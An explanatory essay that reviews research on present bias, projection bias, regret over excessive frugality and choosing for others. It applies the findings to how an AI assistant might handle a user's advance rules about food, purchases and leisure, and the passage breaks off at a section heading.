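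The late fee was also very weak, because the lender could collect it only from people who eventually repaid. The instalments may have worked more as reminders or targets than as a restraint. If so, the trial is better evidence for giving people a schedule than for overruling them. Both the planner and the chooser would presumably like to keep the gold.

Sellers may have a financial reason not to offer commitment. On a typical loan, the lender gives 70 against gold worth 100. If the borrower defaults, the lender keeps the gold and makes a 43% profit, compared with 22.5% in interest if she repays on the last day. By a rough estimate, the structured loan reduced profits by 12% to 19% per borrower, which helps explain why no pawnshop in the city offered it outside the trial. A company whose assistant earned commission on food deliveries would have a similar reason not to suggest a diet rule.

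Mandates don't always help. In the savings example, forcing a penalty of 215 on the woman with a beta of 0.5 would make her save, but it would leave her 15.5 pesos worse off on average because of the risk to her income. DiTraglia and colleagues contrast their borrowers with the American payday borrowers whom Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied. Only 3% of the payday loans ended in default, and borrowers predicted their future borrowing to within 4 percentage points. The borrowers valued an incentive to stop borrowing, but it worked less well than they expected. Allcott and colleagues concluded that banning the loans was unlikely to make people better off.

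### What an advance instruction tells an assistant

When Alice writes her diet rule, she states a goal and predicts what will keep her to it. The field evidence gives more reason to doubt the prediction than the goal. The women in the first and third rows of the savings table have the same goal, sign the same contract and expect the same result, so an assistant that read only their instructions couldn't tell which of them it would harm. An assistant could respect Alice's wish to eat better and still tell her that a small charge for each burger may cost her money without changing what she eats.

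The assistant could also learn quickly from what happens next. More than half of the defaulters in John's trial stopped right after their opening deposit. If Alice breaks her rule and pays the charge in each of the first three weeks, the assistant should suspend the charge and ask her, when she is calm, whether she wants a different rule or none. A rule she renews after a month is better evidence of what she wants than the one she first wrote, since many of the savers changed their minds once they had tried the contract. A rule she proposes herself should also count for more than one she accepts at the assistant's suggestion, because some people seem to agree to almost any contract they are offered.

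The assistant shouldn't conclude that Alice doesn't need help just because she has never written a rule. Most of the pawnshop borrowers who would have declined structure seem to have saved money with it. But DiTraglia and colleagues could measure that saving in pesos across thousands of randomly assigned loans. An assistant has no comparable measure of what Alice would gain from eating fewer burgers. It has good grounds to offer her a rule she can easily drop, but much weaker grounds to impose one.

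## How well calm and tempted states predict each other

One argument for siding with the planner is that she decides in advance, with nothing immediate at stake, but this also means she has to guess how she will feel later. When Alice writes her diet rule after Sunday lunch, she has to predict how tempting a burger will be on Thursday evening, when she may be tired and hungry.

When people are calm, they underestimate how much hunger, pain, fear or craving will change what they want. While in one of those states, they also underestimate how different they will feel once it passes. George Loewenstein, an economist who studies emotion, calls this a hot-cold empathy gap, with calm as the "cold" state and the others as "hot" ones.

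Calm people can underestimate how strongly they will feel later. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) describes an experiment in which Loewenstein and two colleagues offered people either a chocolate bar or the answers to a general knowledge quiz. People who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than people who had tried the quiz and become curious. In a study of pain, people who had not yet put a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. People can also make the opposite error, as when hungry people in restaurants order more than they can eat. This error can be serious, and *Hot-cold empathy gap*, an online reference entry, gives the example of cancer patients who have to choose a treatment right after hearing their diagnosis.

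*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) describes a study of craving among heroin addicts who came to a clinic for buprenorphine, a substitute drug. The addicts chose between an extra dose and extra cash, to be received at a visit five days later. Half chose just before that day's dose and half just after. Those who chose before their dose valued the extra dose almost twice as much, although their craving that day had no bearing on how they would feel five days later.

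### A formula for the error

Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people usually get the direction of a change in their tastes right but underestimate its size. They call this projection bias, and in its simplest form

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

where α (alpha) is between 0 and 1. At 0, the prediction is accurate. At 1, the person expects to feel exactly as she does now.

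Suppose Alice is hungry at five o'clock and considers ordering a large pizza for the next day, to arrive just after a team lunch. The pizza would be worth 10 to her if she were hungry and 2 if she were full, and it costs the equivalent of 5. With α at 0.5, she expects it to be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so she orders it. She is full when it arrives and ends up 3 worse off. With α at 0.3, she would expect it to be worth 4.4 and would not order it.

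An experiment with coffee mugs gives some idea of how large α is. People who had just received a mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed $3.93 and non-owners $4.39. Both guesses were a little over half way from the group's own price to the other group's actual price, which corresponds to an α of about 0.45. However, they were predicting other people's feelings, and might predict their own better.

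### Hungry and full workers

Read and van Leeuwen's snack study also tests this error. In the study, 200 workers in Amsterdam chose a snack to receive a week later. They chose either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, and the snack was due at one of the same two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Snack due late in the afternoon (hungry) | Snack due after lunch (full) |
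|---|---|---|
| **Chose late in the afternoon (hungry)** | 78% | 42% |
| **Chose after lunch (full)** | 56% | 26% |

Workers in the top left and bottom right cells were choosing for a state they were already in, so we can treat those figures as accurate predictions. On that assumption, hunger raises the share by 52 points. Full workers choosing for a hungry afternoon allowed for only 30 of those points, and hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full allowed for 36. If we use these shares as a rough proxy for utility, α is about 0.42 for full workers and 0.31 for hungry ones.

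When the snacks arrived, Read and van Leeuwen let everyone choose again. The share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 78% to about 92% among workers who were hungry both times, and from 26% to about 70% among those who had just eaten lunch both times. A difference in hunger can't explain either increase. Read and van Leeuwen compare these workers to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how a craving feels, but they expect to have more self-control in the future than they have now. Some of the workers may also have learned something about how they felt that day, as Strack and Taubinsky's model allows.

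The earlier choice still seemed to have some influence on which snack workers took. Of those who were full when the snack arrived, about 82% took an unhealthy one if they had first chosen while hungry, compared with about 70% if they had first chosen while full. Read and van Leeuwen noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, an assistant that asked for Alice's plans after lunch would probably get her to eat more salad, but those plans wouldn't be a better forecast of what she would enjoy when hungry.

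### Coats ordered in cold weather

Mail-order returns offer evidence from outside the laboratory. A warm coat is worth more on a cold day, so people who project today's weather onto the rest of the winter should order coats they later return. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) tested this with about two million orders for cold-weather items. When the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the chance of a return was 3.95% higher in relative terms, so a return rate of 10% would become about 10.4%. The effect is small, but fitting a version of the formula to the data gave an α of about 0.5.

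Cold days may also attract less committed buyers, who return more of what they order. And some customers may be wrong about the weather rather than their tastes, because a cold snap makes them expect a hard winter. Buchheim and Kolaska, who study advance bookings for an outdoor cinema, discuss this mistake about the weather and add another explanation, that the weather at the time of a decision affects which options people notice. An assistant would need a different remedy for each. It could show a better forecast to a customer who expects the wrong weather, but a forecast won't help someone who misjudges how often she will want to wear a heavy coat.

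Projection bias also predicts that people will overvalue convertibles and houses with swimming pools on warm days, and four-wheel-drive cars on cold ones. Those mistakes would cost more than buying an unwanted coat, because a buyer can't return a house the way they can return a coat.

### When people expect too much change

Loewenstein and colleagues say that virtually all the evidence they know of fits projection bias. The one possible exception they give is noise, which people expect to get used to but tend to find more irritating over time. Some research that Read and van Leeuwen cite is also hard to reconcile with projection bias. Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell found that people greatly overestimated how quickly they would tire of the same food or music. In another study, people who chose snacks in advance picked more variety than they wanted when the time came. In both cases, people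 expected their tastes to change more than they actually did.

If Alice is like them, she might plan seven different dinners on Sunday and then want Monday's again on Tuesday. An assistant should therefore compare her plans with what she later chose and how much she liked it, rather than apply a standard correction, with α at 0.5, to everything she plans.

Experience doesn't reliably correct projection bias either. People get hungry every day and still misjudge hunger. In one experiment, buyers' agents at first offered an object's owners too little for it. They raised their offers over five rounds of feedback, but started too low again when the researchers switched to a different object of similar value. They had learned what to offer for the first object, but not that owning something makes people value it more.

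### Mistakes on the planner's side

Projection bias can push Alice towards or away from whatever is immediately pleasant, depending on how she feels when she decides, whereas present bias always pushes her towards it. She may mispredict her own enjoyment even if her preferences are consistent.

Suppose Alice has no present bias and an α of 0.5. A burger does her 3 units of harm, as before, but the pleasure depends on how hungry she is.

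| Pleasure from a burger | After a skipped lunch | On an ordinary evening | After a big meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Predicted after a skipped lunch | 4.5 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Predicted after a big meal | 2.75 | 1.5 | 1 |

Alice should have the burger only when she has skipped lunch. If she writes her rule after a big meal, she expects a burger to give her only 2.75 units of pleasure when she has skipped lunch, so the planner mistakenly bans burgers even on those days. If she rewrites the rule when she has skipped lunch, she expects 3.25 units from a burger on an ordinary evening, so the chooser mistakenly allows burgers then too. But the hungry Alice is right about the burger she wants to eat now, since she doesn't have to imagine being hungry.

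This weakens the earlier suggestion that the assistant ask Alice on Sunday what she would want on an evening when she had missed lunch. She would make some allowance for her hunger, but probably not enough. Answers about imaginary situations may be especially unreliable when the experience is unpleasant. Camerer reports in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap in hypothetical and real aversive choices* that people paid more to avoid unpleasant foods when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical.

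Alice's answers are more trustworthy when they go against her current state. In the model, she overrates next week's burger whenever she is hungrier now than she will be then. If she still turns it down, she would also turn it down with an accurate prediction. Similarly, if she has just eaten and still wants an exception for evenings when she has skipped lunch, the assistant can be fairly confident that the exception is good.

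The stakes are much higher when people leave instructions about their medical care in case they become too ill to decide. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study that asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer. Only 10% of healthy people said yes, compared with 42% of cancer patients. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that some healthy people would refuse treatment they would later want. A patient's own answer can change too. When 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care rated their will to live on a 100-point scale, their ratings fluctuated by an average of 30% over twelve hours and by more than 60% over thirty days. If a patient can still answer, it makes sense to ask more than once, on different days.

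### Requests that outlast the mood

An assistant could start by separating requests that take effect now from requests that apply later. If Alice has skipped lunch and asks for a burger tonight, projection bias gives the assistant no reason to doubt how much she will enjoy it. If she also asks it to delete her diet rule, she is predicting what she will want on evenings when she is less hungry. The earlier test for a change of values, asking what she wants next week, can give the wrong answer while she is hungry. In the table above, a hungry Alice would say that she wants burgers then too, even though her values haven't changed. The assistant should ask again after dinner and treat the rule as settled only if her answer is the same.

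If Alice orders tonight for delivery next week, present bias has little influence because nothing immediate is at stake. But she is still choosing while hungry, so projection bias can still affect her order. To reduce it, the assistant has to delay the decision, not just the delivery, until she is no longer hungry.

The benefit of waiting is greatest for purchases that last. Suppose a 100-day gym pass costs 120 and Alice would get 1 unit of value from it on an average day, or 100 in all, so she shouldn't buy it. But on one day in ten she is so keen on exercise that a day's access seems worth 1.5. With α at 0.5, she then values the pass at 100 × 1.25 = 125 and buys it. If she considers the pass on a single random day, the chance that she buys it is 10%. If she considers it on 20 different days, the chance rises to about 88%, because she can change her mind after declining but not after buying.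 An assistant that lets her buy anything at any moment with one message gives her many more days on which she might buy.

If the assistant asked her to confirm the purchase a day later, she would buy the pass only after two keen days in a row, and the chance of her buying it over the same 20 days would fall to about 17%. This assumes that each day's mood is independent of the last. If her enthusiasm usually lasts a week, the assistant should wait more than a week before asking her to confirm.

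Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that gym members on a flat monthly fee paid about $17 per visit when they could have paid $10 each time. They attribute this mainly to people overestimating their self-control. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that members also expect the enthusiasm they feel when they sign up to last, but concede that this is unlikely to explain why people put off cancelling.

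Many places have cooling-off laws that let customers cancel certain purchases within a few days. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that these laws also give sellers less reason to get customers excited, since excited buyers may later return the goods. But people tend to become attached to what they own without foreseeing it, so they may keep something they would not have bought in a calmer mood. An assistant could avoid this problem by holding the order before payment. It should skip the wait when a delay would hurt the user or the purchase is easy to undo.

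### Reminders, and guessing how a user feels

A reminder does little against present bias, but it can help if Alice is mispredicting her own tastes. When she orders a large pizza for tomorrow's lunch, the assistant could mention that she left half of each of the last three. If she has abandoned her rule on most of the days when she skipped lunch, the assistant should also remind the planner of this on Sunday, before she writes the same rule again.

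The assistant needs to record Alice's reactions soon after each meal because, as Read and van Leeuwen note, people partly reconstruct past desires from present ones. When she is hungry, she may remember enjoying every pizza. The record should also concern the same kind of decision, because the buyers' agents carried so little over from one object to the next. Helping people think about change may also work. Peter Ubel, Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson found that prompting healthy people to think carefully about how patients adapt to illness sometimes brought their predictions closer to what patients report.

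A more ambitious assistant might try to detect hunger or stress from Alice's typing, sleep or heart rate. Even a fairly accurate detector would often give false alarms. Suppose she is very hungry when she makes one request in five, and the detector flags 80% of those requests but also 20% of the other requests. Half of its warnings would then come when she wasn't very hungry, and she would face needless delays and questions.

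Data about a user's state is also valuable to anyone who wants to sell her something. Loewenstein and colleagues expect sellers to press people to decide while they are excited, and to make buying quick, as one-click shopping does. A company that knew when Alice was hungry could use that knowledge to protect her or to show her a burger ad.

The assistant could instead go by the time of day, which reveals much less about Alice and may be good enough. Read and van Leeuwen didn't measure hunger, but they found that the time of day alone made a large difference to what people chose. People may also have been tired in the late afternoon, so the time is only a crude guide to hunger. The assistant could suggest that Alice not change any long-term rules between five o'clock and dinner. It could also ask whether she has eaten, and discard the answer once the order is settled.

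## Regret over too much self-control

An assistant that always sides with restraint assumes that people go wrong by indulging too much. Alice may well eat too many burgers, but other people work through their holidays and later wish they hadn't. Marketing researchers use the term hyperopia, or long-sightedness, for giving up present pleasures through excessive self-control and later regretting it.

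Hyperopia can reverse the usual roles, so that the planner wants the pleasure and the momentary chooser asks for restraint. Suppose a user tells her assistant in January to book a weekend by the sea in June. When June comes, she tells it to cancel the trip and save the money, although she can easily afford to go. An assistant that assumed the more frugal instruction must come from the planner would serve the wrong self.

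### Choosing a massage over more money

Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, looked for people who wanted protection from their own frugality. They asked airport travellers whether, if they won a lottery, they would want a luxury or at least its value in cash. Someone who simply likes massages should choose $80 over a $70 massage, because she can buy the massage and keep $10. Yet across 15 versions of the choice, a median of 24% chose the luxury.

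Some people who chose a luxury over a larger amount of cash may have answered carelessly, so Kivetz and Simonson ran a comparison with 201 travellers. In one group, 25% chose a $70 massage or facial over $80 in cash. In another, only 9% chose $70 of grocery credit over the same cash. If we treat that 9% as careless answers, about 16% still had some reason to want the massage or facial. The travellers don't seem to have valued massages more than food, since 63% of a third group preferred the groceries.

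The reason seems to be that people expected to spend the cash sensibly. In a hypothetical lottery, 40 women chose an $80 spa treatment over $85 in cash, and 83% of them explained that the treatment would make sure they enjoyed themselves. One wrote that the cash "would end up going into the rent".

Guilt could make this a sensible choice. Suppose a massage is worth 8 units to a woman and paying bills with the same money is worth 6, but she feels 3 units of guilt whenever she spends cash on herself. If she wins the cash, the massage is worth only 8 − 3 = 5, so she pays the bills. If she chooses the massage as her prize weeks ahead and feels no guilt about it, she gets the full 8. In the planner-doer model, she feels more guilt than her planner would like.

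In a real lottery, 122 women chose either $85 in cash or a spa treatment worth up to $80 as their prize. When the draw was a week away, 18% chose the spa treatment, compared with 36% when it was 14 weeks away. Kivetz and Simonson conclude that people find it easier to commit to pleasure well in advance. But different women chose at each delay, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone changed her mind, and some may have expected to have more money to spare in three months. Four hypothetical versions found differences in the same direction, but none was statistically significant. Most people preferred the cash in every version, so these results describe a minority.

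### How regret changes with time

*Repenting Hyperopia* (Kivetz and Keinan, 2006) argues that guilt about indulgence fades over the years, while the feeling of having missed out grows. The manuscript version describes an experiment with 63 people at an airport and in a park. Some were asked to recall choosing work over pleasure, and others choosing pleasure over work, either in the past week or at least five years earlier. The table shows how they felt about that choice at the time of the study, on a scale from 1 to 7.

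| | Choice made last week | Choice made at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose work: regret** | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| **Chose work: feeling of missing out** | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| **Chose pleasure: regret** | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| **Chose pleasure: guilt** | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Regret about work was higher for the older choices but still below the middle of the scale, and each group had only about 16 people. People also picked their own examples, and they are more likely to remember an evening of work from years ago if it made them miss a friend's wedding than if it made them miss a television programme.

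A survey about winter holidays is less open to that objection, because everyone had to consider a particular break. Keinan and Kivetz asked 69 students about either the break that had just ended or the one a year before. For the recent break, students' regrets about not studying, working or saving enough were stronger than their regrets about not enjoying themselves, travelling or spending enough, by 0.5 points on a five-point agreement scale. For the earlier break, regrets about missed pleasure were stronger by 0.7 points. Among 24 alumni at a reunion, looking back 40 years, the gap in favour of pleasure was even larger, though on this measure they didn't differ reliably from the students looking back one year. Former students whose careers went badly may be less likely to attend reunions, and they might wish they had studied more.

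People can also anticipate these regrets if someone prompts them. Keinan and Kivetz (2008), in *Remedying Hyperopia*, offered 122 students a choice between two lottery prizes, a $30 drugstore voucher and a year's subscription to a nightlife magazine. Of those who first considered which choice they would regret more in ten years, 68% chose the magazine. The figure was 34% for those who considered how they would feel the next day, and 40% for those who were not asked about regret.

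The effect lasted long enough to influence shopping. On a bus to a mall, 57 shoppers considered whether they would regret buying an expensive item of clothing or a cheaper one. Those who thought ten years ahead later described 43% of their purchases as things they wanted but didn't need, compared with 26% for those who thought one day ahead. In another experiment, 74 students imagined looking back on their Thanksgiving weekend, either 40 years later or the following week. The first group spent an average of $134 and the second $93, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

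The psychologists Gilovich and Medvec had found that people regret actions more in the short run and failures to act more in the long run. That could explain the pattern if people think of indulgence as doing something and restraint as doing nothing. But all the regrets in the Thanksgiving experiment were about things people had failed to do. When people took the longer view, expected regret about not having enough fun rose from 2.3 to 2.8 on a five-point scale, while expected regret about not working or saving enough fell from 2.9 to 2.2.

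The evidence that regret about restraint grows is stronger than the evidence that regret about indulgence fades. When Keinan and Kivetz repeated the work-or-pleasure experiment with students, regret about choosing work was again higher for older choices, at 2.5 compared with 1.4. Regret about choosing pleasure was lower, at 2.2 compared with 2.8, but this difference could easily have been chance. Kivetz was an author of all three papers, so a larger test by other researchers would be valuable. Some support comes from a study by a University of Illinois researcher, which, according to the university, found that people who think about themselves ten years ahead want to enjoy life and deliberately indulge.

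### What later regret leaves out

A person looking back feels some consequences of a choice more than others, depending on how much time has passed. Suppose a student can go to a party the night before a deadline. The party brings 5 units of pleasure that night and 1 unit from memories years later, but it causes trouble with the deadline the next day. The table shows what she would feel if she cared only about consequences still to come.

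| | Trouble costs 7 | Trouble costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole effect of going** | 5 − 7 + 1 = −1 | 5 − 4 + 1 = +2 |
| **Still to come the next morning** | −7 + 1 = −6 | −4 + 1 = −3 |
| **Still to come years later** | +1 | +1 |

In both cases, she regrets the party the next morning and is glad about it years later. But going was a mistake if the trouble amounted to 7 and a good decision if it amounted to 4, so we can't tell from her feelings at either time whether she should have gone. A defender of the chooser therefore can't rely on regret in old age, just as a defender of the planner can't rely on regret the morning after.

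Real people don't ignore the past completely, but they may forget what their restraint achieved. Someone with a comfortable income at sixty may miss the trips she didn't take at twenty and forget that the weeks she spent studying instead contributed to that income. But her guilt at the time may have been excessive, and if so, its fading would correct a mistake. Keinan and Kivetz mention an experiment from the 2006 paper in which the reversal was weaker when the researchers encouraged people to think analytically about the choice rather than go by their feelings. So long-term regret is probably not just a more careful judgement.

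Another weakness of predicted regret is that nobody checked ten years later whether the students who chose the drugstore voucher regretted it. We also can't decide which prediction to trust by assuming that the longer view is better, because that is what we want to find out.

These problems are easy to see with food. Keinan and Kivetz asked train travellers to imagine choosing between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Only 27% expected to regret the fruit more after a day, but 78% expected to after five years. No single slice of cake does harm that anyone could detect after five years, even if someone eats cake every night and becomes ill from it.

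Keinan and Kivetz accept that smokers and compulsive buyers can regret their indulgence for a long time. They suggest that regret is more likely to last when someone knew she was making a mistake, and to fade when both options were worth having. Alice may go on regretting a burger if she said "I know I shouldn't" as she ordered it, but she may later be glad that she broke her diet to have burgers with an old friend.

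### Pleasures people keep putting off

People may also put off pleasures that are already available to them. In *Procrastination of enjoyable experiences*, Shu and Gneezy (2010) gave 64 undergraduates certificates for a café. Ten of the 32 students whose certificates were valid for three weeks used them, compared with two of the 32 who had two months. Other students had predicted that people would use the longer certificates more. *#80 Someday Never Comes*, a summary of the research, adds that people visiting a city for two weeks saw more of its sights than residents did in a year. But visitors usually come to see the sights, so the certificate study is better evidence.

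Ordinary present bias could produce the same result. Suppose a naive person with a beta of 0.5 has a voucher for a spa visit. Booking the visit takes 1 unit of effort today and brings 3 units of pleasure next week, so booking today is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5 to her. Booking tomorrow looks better, at 0.5 × (−1 + 3) = +1, so she leaves it until the last possible day. If each day there is a 2% chance that she forgets about the voucher for good, she has about a 65% chance of using one that lasts three weeks, but only a 30% chance of using one that lasts two months. Her problem is too little self-control, although to others she looks like someone who never treats herself. *Procrastination Talk* makes a similar point about the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose last words were supposedly that he wished he had drunk more champagne. It notes that Keynes was a workaholic, so even this regret may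 have come from present bias.

People may also wait because they want the occasion to be special. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Shu and Sharif on people who save a bottle of wine or a concert pass for a perfect moment and end up wasting it. Hagen and O'Brien (2025), in *Lost time undermines return behavior*, found that the longer people have gone without doing something enjoyable, the longer they put off doing it again. In one experiment, 200 students could either write a note of thanks to a close friend or do a dull task. When they had been in touch recently, 55% wrote the note, compared with 41% after a gap of about a year.

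Hagen and O'Brien asked the students how happy they felt immediately afterwards, so this evidence doesn't depend on distant memories. The students with the long gap were less happy, at 3.4 compared with 4.3 on a seven-point scale. About half the difference disappeared when Hagen and O'Brien accounted for which task each student had chosen. But the students weren't assigned to a task at random, so we can't be sure that those who avoided writing would have enjoyed it.

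### Committing to pleasure

A commitment device can protect a planned pleasure as well as a diet. When the user asks her assistant to cancel her weekend by the sea, it could remind her what she said in January and ask what has changed. If she has lost her job, it should cancel the trip. If she just feels guilty about the cost, it could keep the booking until the next day and ask again, as long as she agreed to this in advance and wouldn't lose her refund by waiting.

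The assistant could also suggest that she use a spa voucher within three weeks, even if it is valid for a year. But it shouldn't plan her free time too precisely. Tonietto and Malkoc (2016), in *The Calendar Mindset*, found that scheduling leisure makes it feel more like work and less enjoyable. A rough plan avoids this, so "Saturday afternoon" may be better than "Saturday at 2:15".

Before offering either kind of commitment, the assistant needs evidence of whether this user tends to have too little self-control or too much. It could compare what she planned with what she did, counting the treats she cancelled as well as the burgers she ordered. It should do this separately for food, work and money, because someone who can't resist sweets may also keep putting off her holidays. Without this record, an assistant that usually recommended saving would make an overly frugal user worse off.

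Some users never plan a treat, so the assistant has no earlier instruction to remind them of. It could tell such a user that she has taken four of her 25 days of leave and ask whether she is happy with that. The time frame of the question matters, since asking students about ten years ahead instead of one day doubled the share who chose the magazine. Keinan and Kivetz suggest that sellers of luxury goods ask customers about long-term regret. An assistant should instead ask how she expects to feel both next week and in ten years.

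Frugality alone isn't evidence of a mistake. A retiree who spends much less than she could afford may be depriving herself, but she may also be saving for a nursing home or her children, or she may just like living simply. Suppose she has $400,000 and wants to keep $200,000 for care and $100,000 for her children. The assistant could point out that this leaves $100,000 and ask what she wants to do with it. If she wants to keep that too, the assistant should accept her answer.

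An AI assistant should take more care over pleasures that a user can't have later. If Alice asks it to cancel a trip with her elderly father so she can catch up on work, it should ask whether they could still go next year.

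## Whether people choose more patiently for others than for themselves

An assistant that picks Alice's dinner isn't hungry and can't smell the burger. People sometimes rely on others who don't share their temptation. In 1984, Schelling described drinkers who hand over their car keys and gamblers who tell friends not to lend them money. Kölle and Wenner (2021), in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, think such examples suggest that people are less present-biased about other people's pleasures and burdens than about their own. They note that people who hand over a choice must also trust the other person to do the right thing.

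Some experiments found that people choose more patiently for others than for themselves, some found no difference, and a few found the opposite.

### Money for a stranger

Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2011), in *What Is for Me Is Not for You*, scanned people's brains while they chose between smaller, sooner and larger, later rewards, either for themselves or for a stranger. An immediate reward activated reward-related areas of the brain when people chose for themselves, but not when they chose for the stranger. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that people are less emotionally involved when they choose for someone else, just as they are when all their own options lie in the future. By this measure, someone choosing for another person resembles the planner in models of multiple selves.

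The results for actual choices are less clear. Participants who discounted steeply took the later reward more often for the stranger (47%) than for themselves (39%), but moderate discounters took it slightly less often for the stranger (63%) than for themselves (67%). Kölle and Wenner report that the experiment found no overall difference in present bias.

Carelessness could produce part of this pattern. If people think less carefully when choosing for a stranger, some of their choices will be close to random, which pulls every percentage towards 50. If a quarter of the choices for the stranger were random, the moderate discounters would go from 67% to 63%, which is the whole of the observed change, and the steep discounters would go from 39% to 42%, which is about a third of it. This would happen even if nobody valued the stranger's future more highly than their own.

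*(Im)patience by Proxy* (De Oliveira and Jacobson, 2020) reviews other studies with similarly mixed results. Pronin and colleagues found that people made more patient decisions about money for others, while Rong and colleagues found no difference when the other person was a stranger. Lusk and colleagues found that people sometimes chose a healthier snack for someone else than for themselves. The closest meta-analysis is *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, by Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney. It covers 49 studies of risk, not patience, and begins by noting that earlier findings on risk also disagree.

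### Work for oneself and for someone else

Kölle and Wenner measured present bias more directly, with 240 participants and the tedious task of turning letters into numbers. As in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, participants divided tasks between weeks two and three, first in week one and again when the week-two work was due. But here they did so both for themselves and for another participant.

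People choosing for themselves assigned 4.9% more tasks to week two when they decided in advance than when they decided on the day. The difference was only 1.2% when people chose for someone else. These differences correspond to a beta of about 0.91 for oneself and 0.97 for others, and the figure for others wasn't reliably different from 1.

This is the best evidence here that a proxy can avoid present bias, though the bias was small to begin with. If a burger does 3 units of later harm, Alice and her proxy would disagree only when it brings between 2.73 and 2.91 units of pleasure.

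The difference also disappeared when participants had to divide work between themselves and someone else. If immediate work had bothered them more when it was their own, they would have planned to be generous and then become more selfish on the day, but they didn't. Kölle and Wenner suggest that people may pay less attention to timing when they also have to weigh one person's interests against another's. An assistant choosing Alice's dinner isn't dividing anything between her and itself, so the choices people made purely for someone else are the closer comparison.

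### Proxies who put off more work

De Oliveira and Jacobson found the opposite of what we would expect from a calm proxy. They recruited 220 people in pairs of friends and had them divide dull transcription work between that day and a session six weeks later. Each person made ten decisions for themselves and ten for either their friend or a stranger. In each decision,

minutes today + (minutes later ÷ R) = 60

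where R is the number of minutes of later work that replaces one minute today. With R at 2, for example, someone who works 40 minutes today has to work another 40 in six weeks. Everyone received the same pay, and the researchers carried out one of the twenty decisions.

People who knew nothing about the recipient's patience assigned others 2.1 fewer minutes of work today than they assigned themselves, leaving others more for later. In another version, participants first saw how patient the recipient claimed to be. The table shows how many more or fewer minutes of work people assigned to today for others than for themselves.

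| | For a friend | For a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| **No information** | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| **Saw the recipient's own rating** | +0.1 | −2.5 |

Of these figures, only the −2.8 is clearly different from zero, and the −1.4 is borderline.

De Oliveira and Jacobson think the proxies meant well but underestimated other people's patience. Without information, 34% of participants thought their friend was less patient than themselves, and 22% thought the friend was more patient. But people often wanted to get the work over with. When each minute of work done today replaced exactly one minute later, they chose to do about 39 of their own 60 minutes straight away.

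This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The improvement for friends could be due to chance, and the two versions took place in different years. Proxies could also learn very little from the ratings, because people who called themselves patient didn't divide their work very differently from people who didn't. If the ratings helped at all, they may have done so by reminding proxies that the recipient had preferences of their own.

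The two work experiments don't necessarily conflict, because one measured present bias and the other measured patience overall. Suppose a woman deciding on the day has a beta of 0.91, but also a delta of 1.1 because she expects to be busier later. She gives later work a weight of 0.91 × 1.1, or about 1, compared with work today. Her proxy has a beta of 0.97 but wrongly thinks she cares less about later work, and so uses a delta of 0.95. The proxy gives later work a weight of 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92, and therefore postpones more of it despite being less present-biased. An assistant with no temptations of its own could make the same mistake if it assumed that most users like to put things off.

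The type of outcome may also matter. In *The Self–Other Decision Effect in Intertemporal Choice*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments where the outcome was time instead of money, and also found that people were more likely to pick the smaller, sooner option for others than for themselves. But participants in Kölle and Wenner's experiment were dividing work, and they showed less present bias for others, so the contrast between time and money can't be the whole explanation.

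### Avoiding a bias or missing a cost

Even when a proxy chooses more patiently, the choice isn't necessarily better. Distance may free the proxy from a bias, or it may stop the proxy from feeling something that matters to the other person.

Alice's usual burger gives her 2 units of pleasure and 3 of harm, so a proxy who gives both full weight won't order it. After a terrible day, the pleasure might be 4 units, which makes the burger worth having. But a proxy who can't imagine her day, and counts only half the pleasure, gets 2 − 3 = −1 and doesn't order it either. This decision looks as patient as the first, but it deprives her of a dinner worth having instead of correcting a bias.

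For the same reason, people in Kölle and Wenner's experiment chose consistently for others, but that doesn't prove they chose well. Someone who ignored how tedious the work was would also choose much the same in both weeks. A better test is to compare the choices a proxy makes for a recipient with those the recipient made for herself in advance. If the proxy leaves out only her present bias, the two sets of choices should match. A proxy who also doesn't feel how tired she gets will probably give her more work today than she would have planned.

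Distance can also make a proxy less patient. O'Connell, Christakou and colleagues (2013) suggest that people value a delayed reward less because they find it hard to imagine how much its recipient will enjoy it. If so, a proxy might settle for the reward a stranger can have now, because a stranger's future should be even harder to imagine than one's own.

Knowing the person should help, but the smaller gap for friends in De Oliveira and Jacobson's experiment, if it is real, could come from accountability as much as from familiarity. Friends knew who had chosen for them and could complain afterwards, whereas strangers stayed anonymous.

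Feedback can teach people a lot about someone whose tastes are very different from their own. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, another brain-scanning experiment, the researchers paired patient people with impatient ones. Before choosing for their partner, participants guessed what the partner would pick and then saw the answer. Their guesses were right 89% of the time on average, although the researchers included only people who scored at least 80%.

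But those participants were learning to predict choices, and a present-biased person's choices include her lapses. If an assistant learned to predict Alice's Thursday orders perfectly and then chose what she would have chosen, it would order the burger. De Oliveira and Jacobson describe a manager with a similar problem, who can set deadlines that either suit an employee's taste for procrastination or correct it.

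### Which choices people hand over

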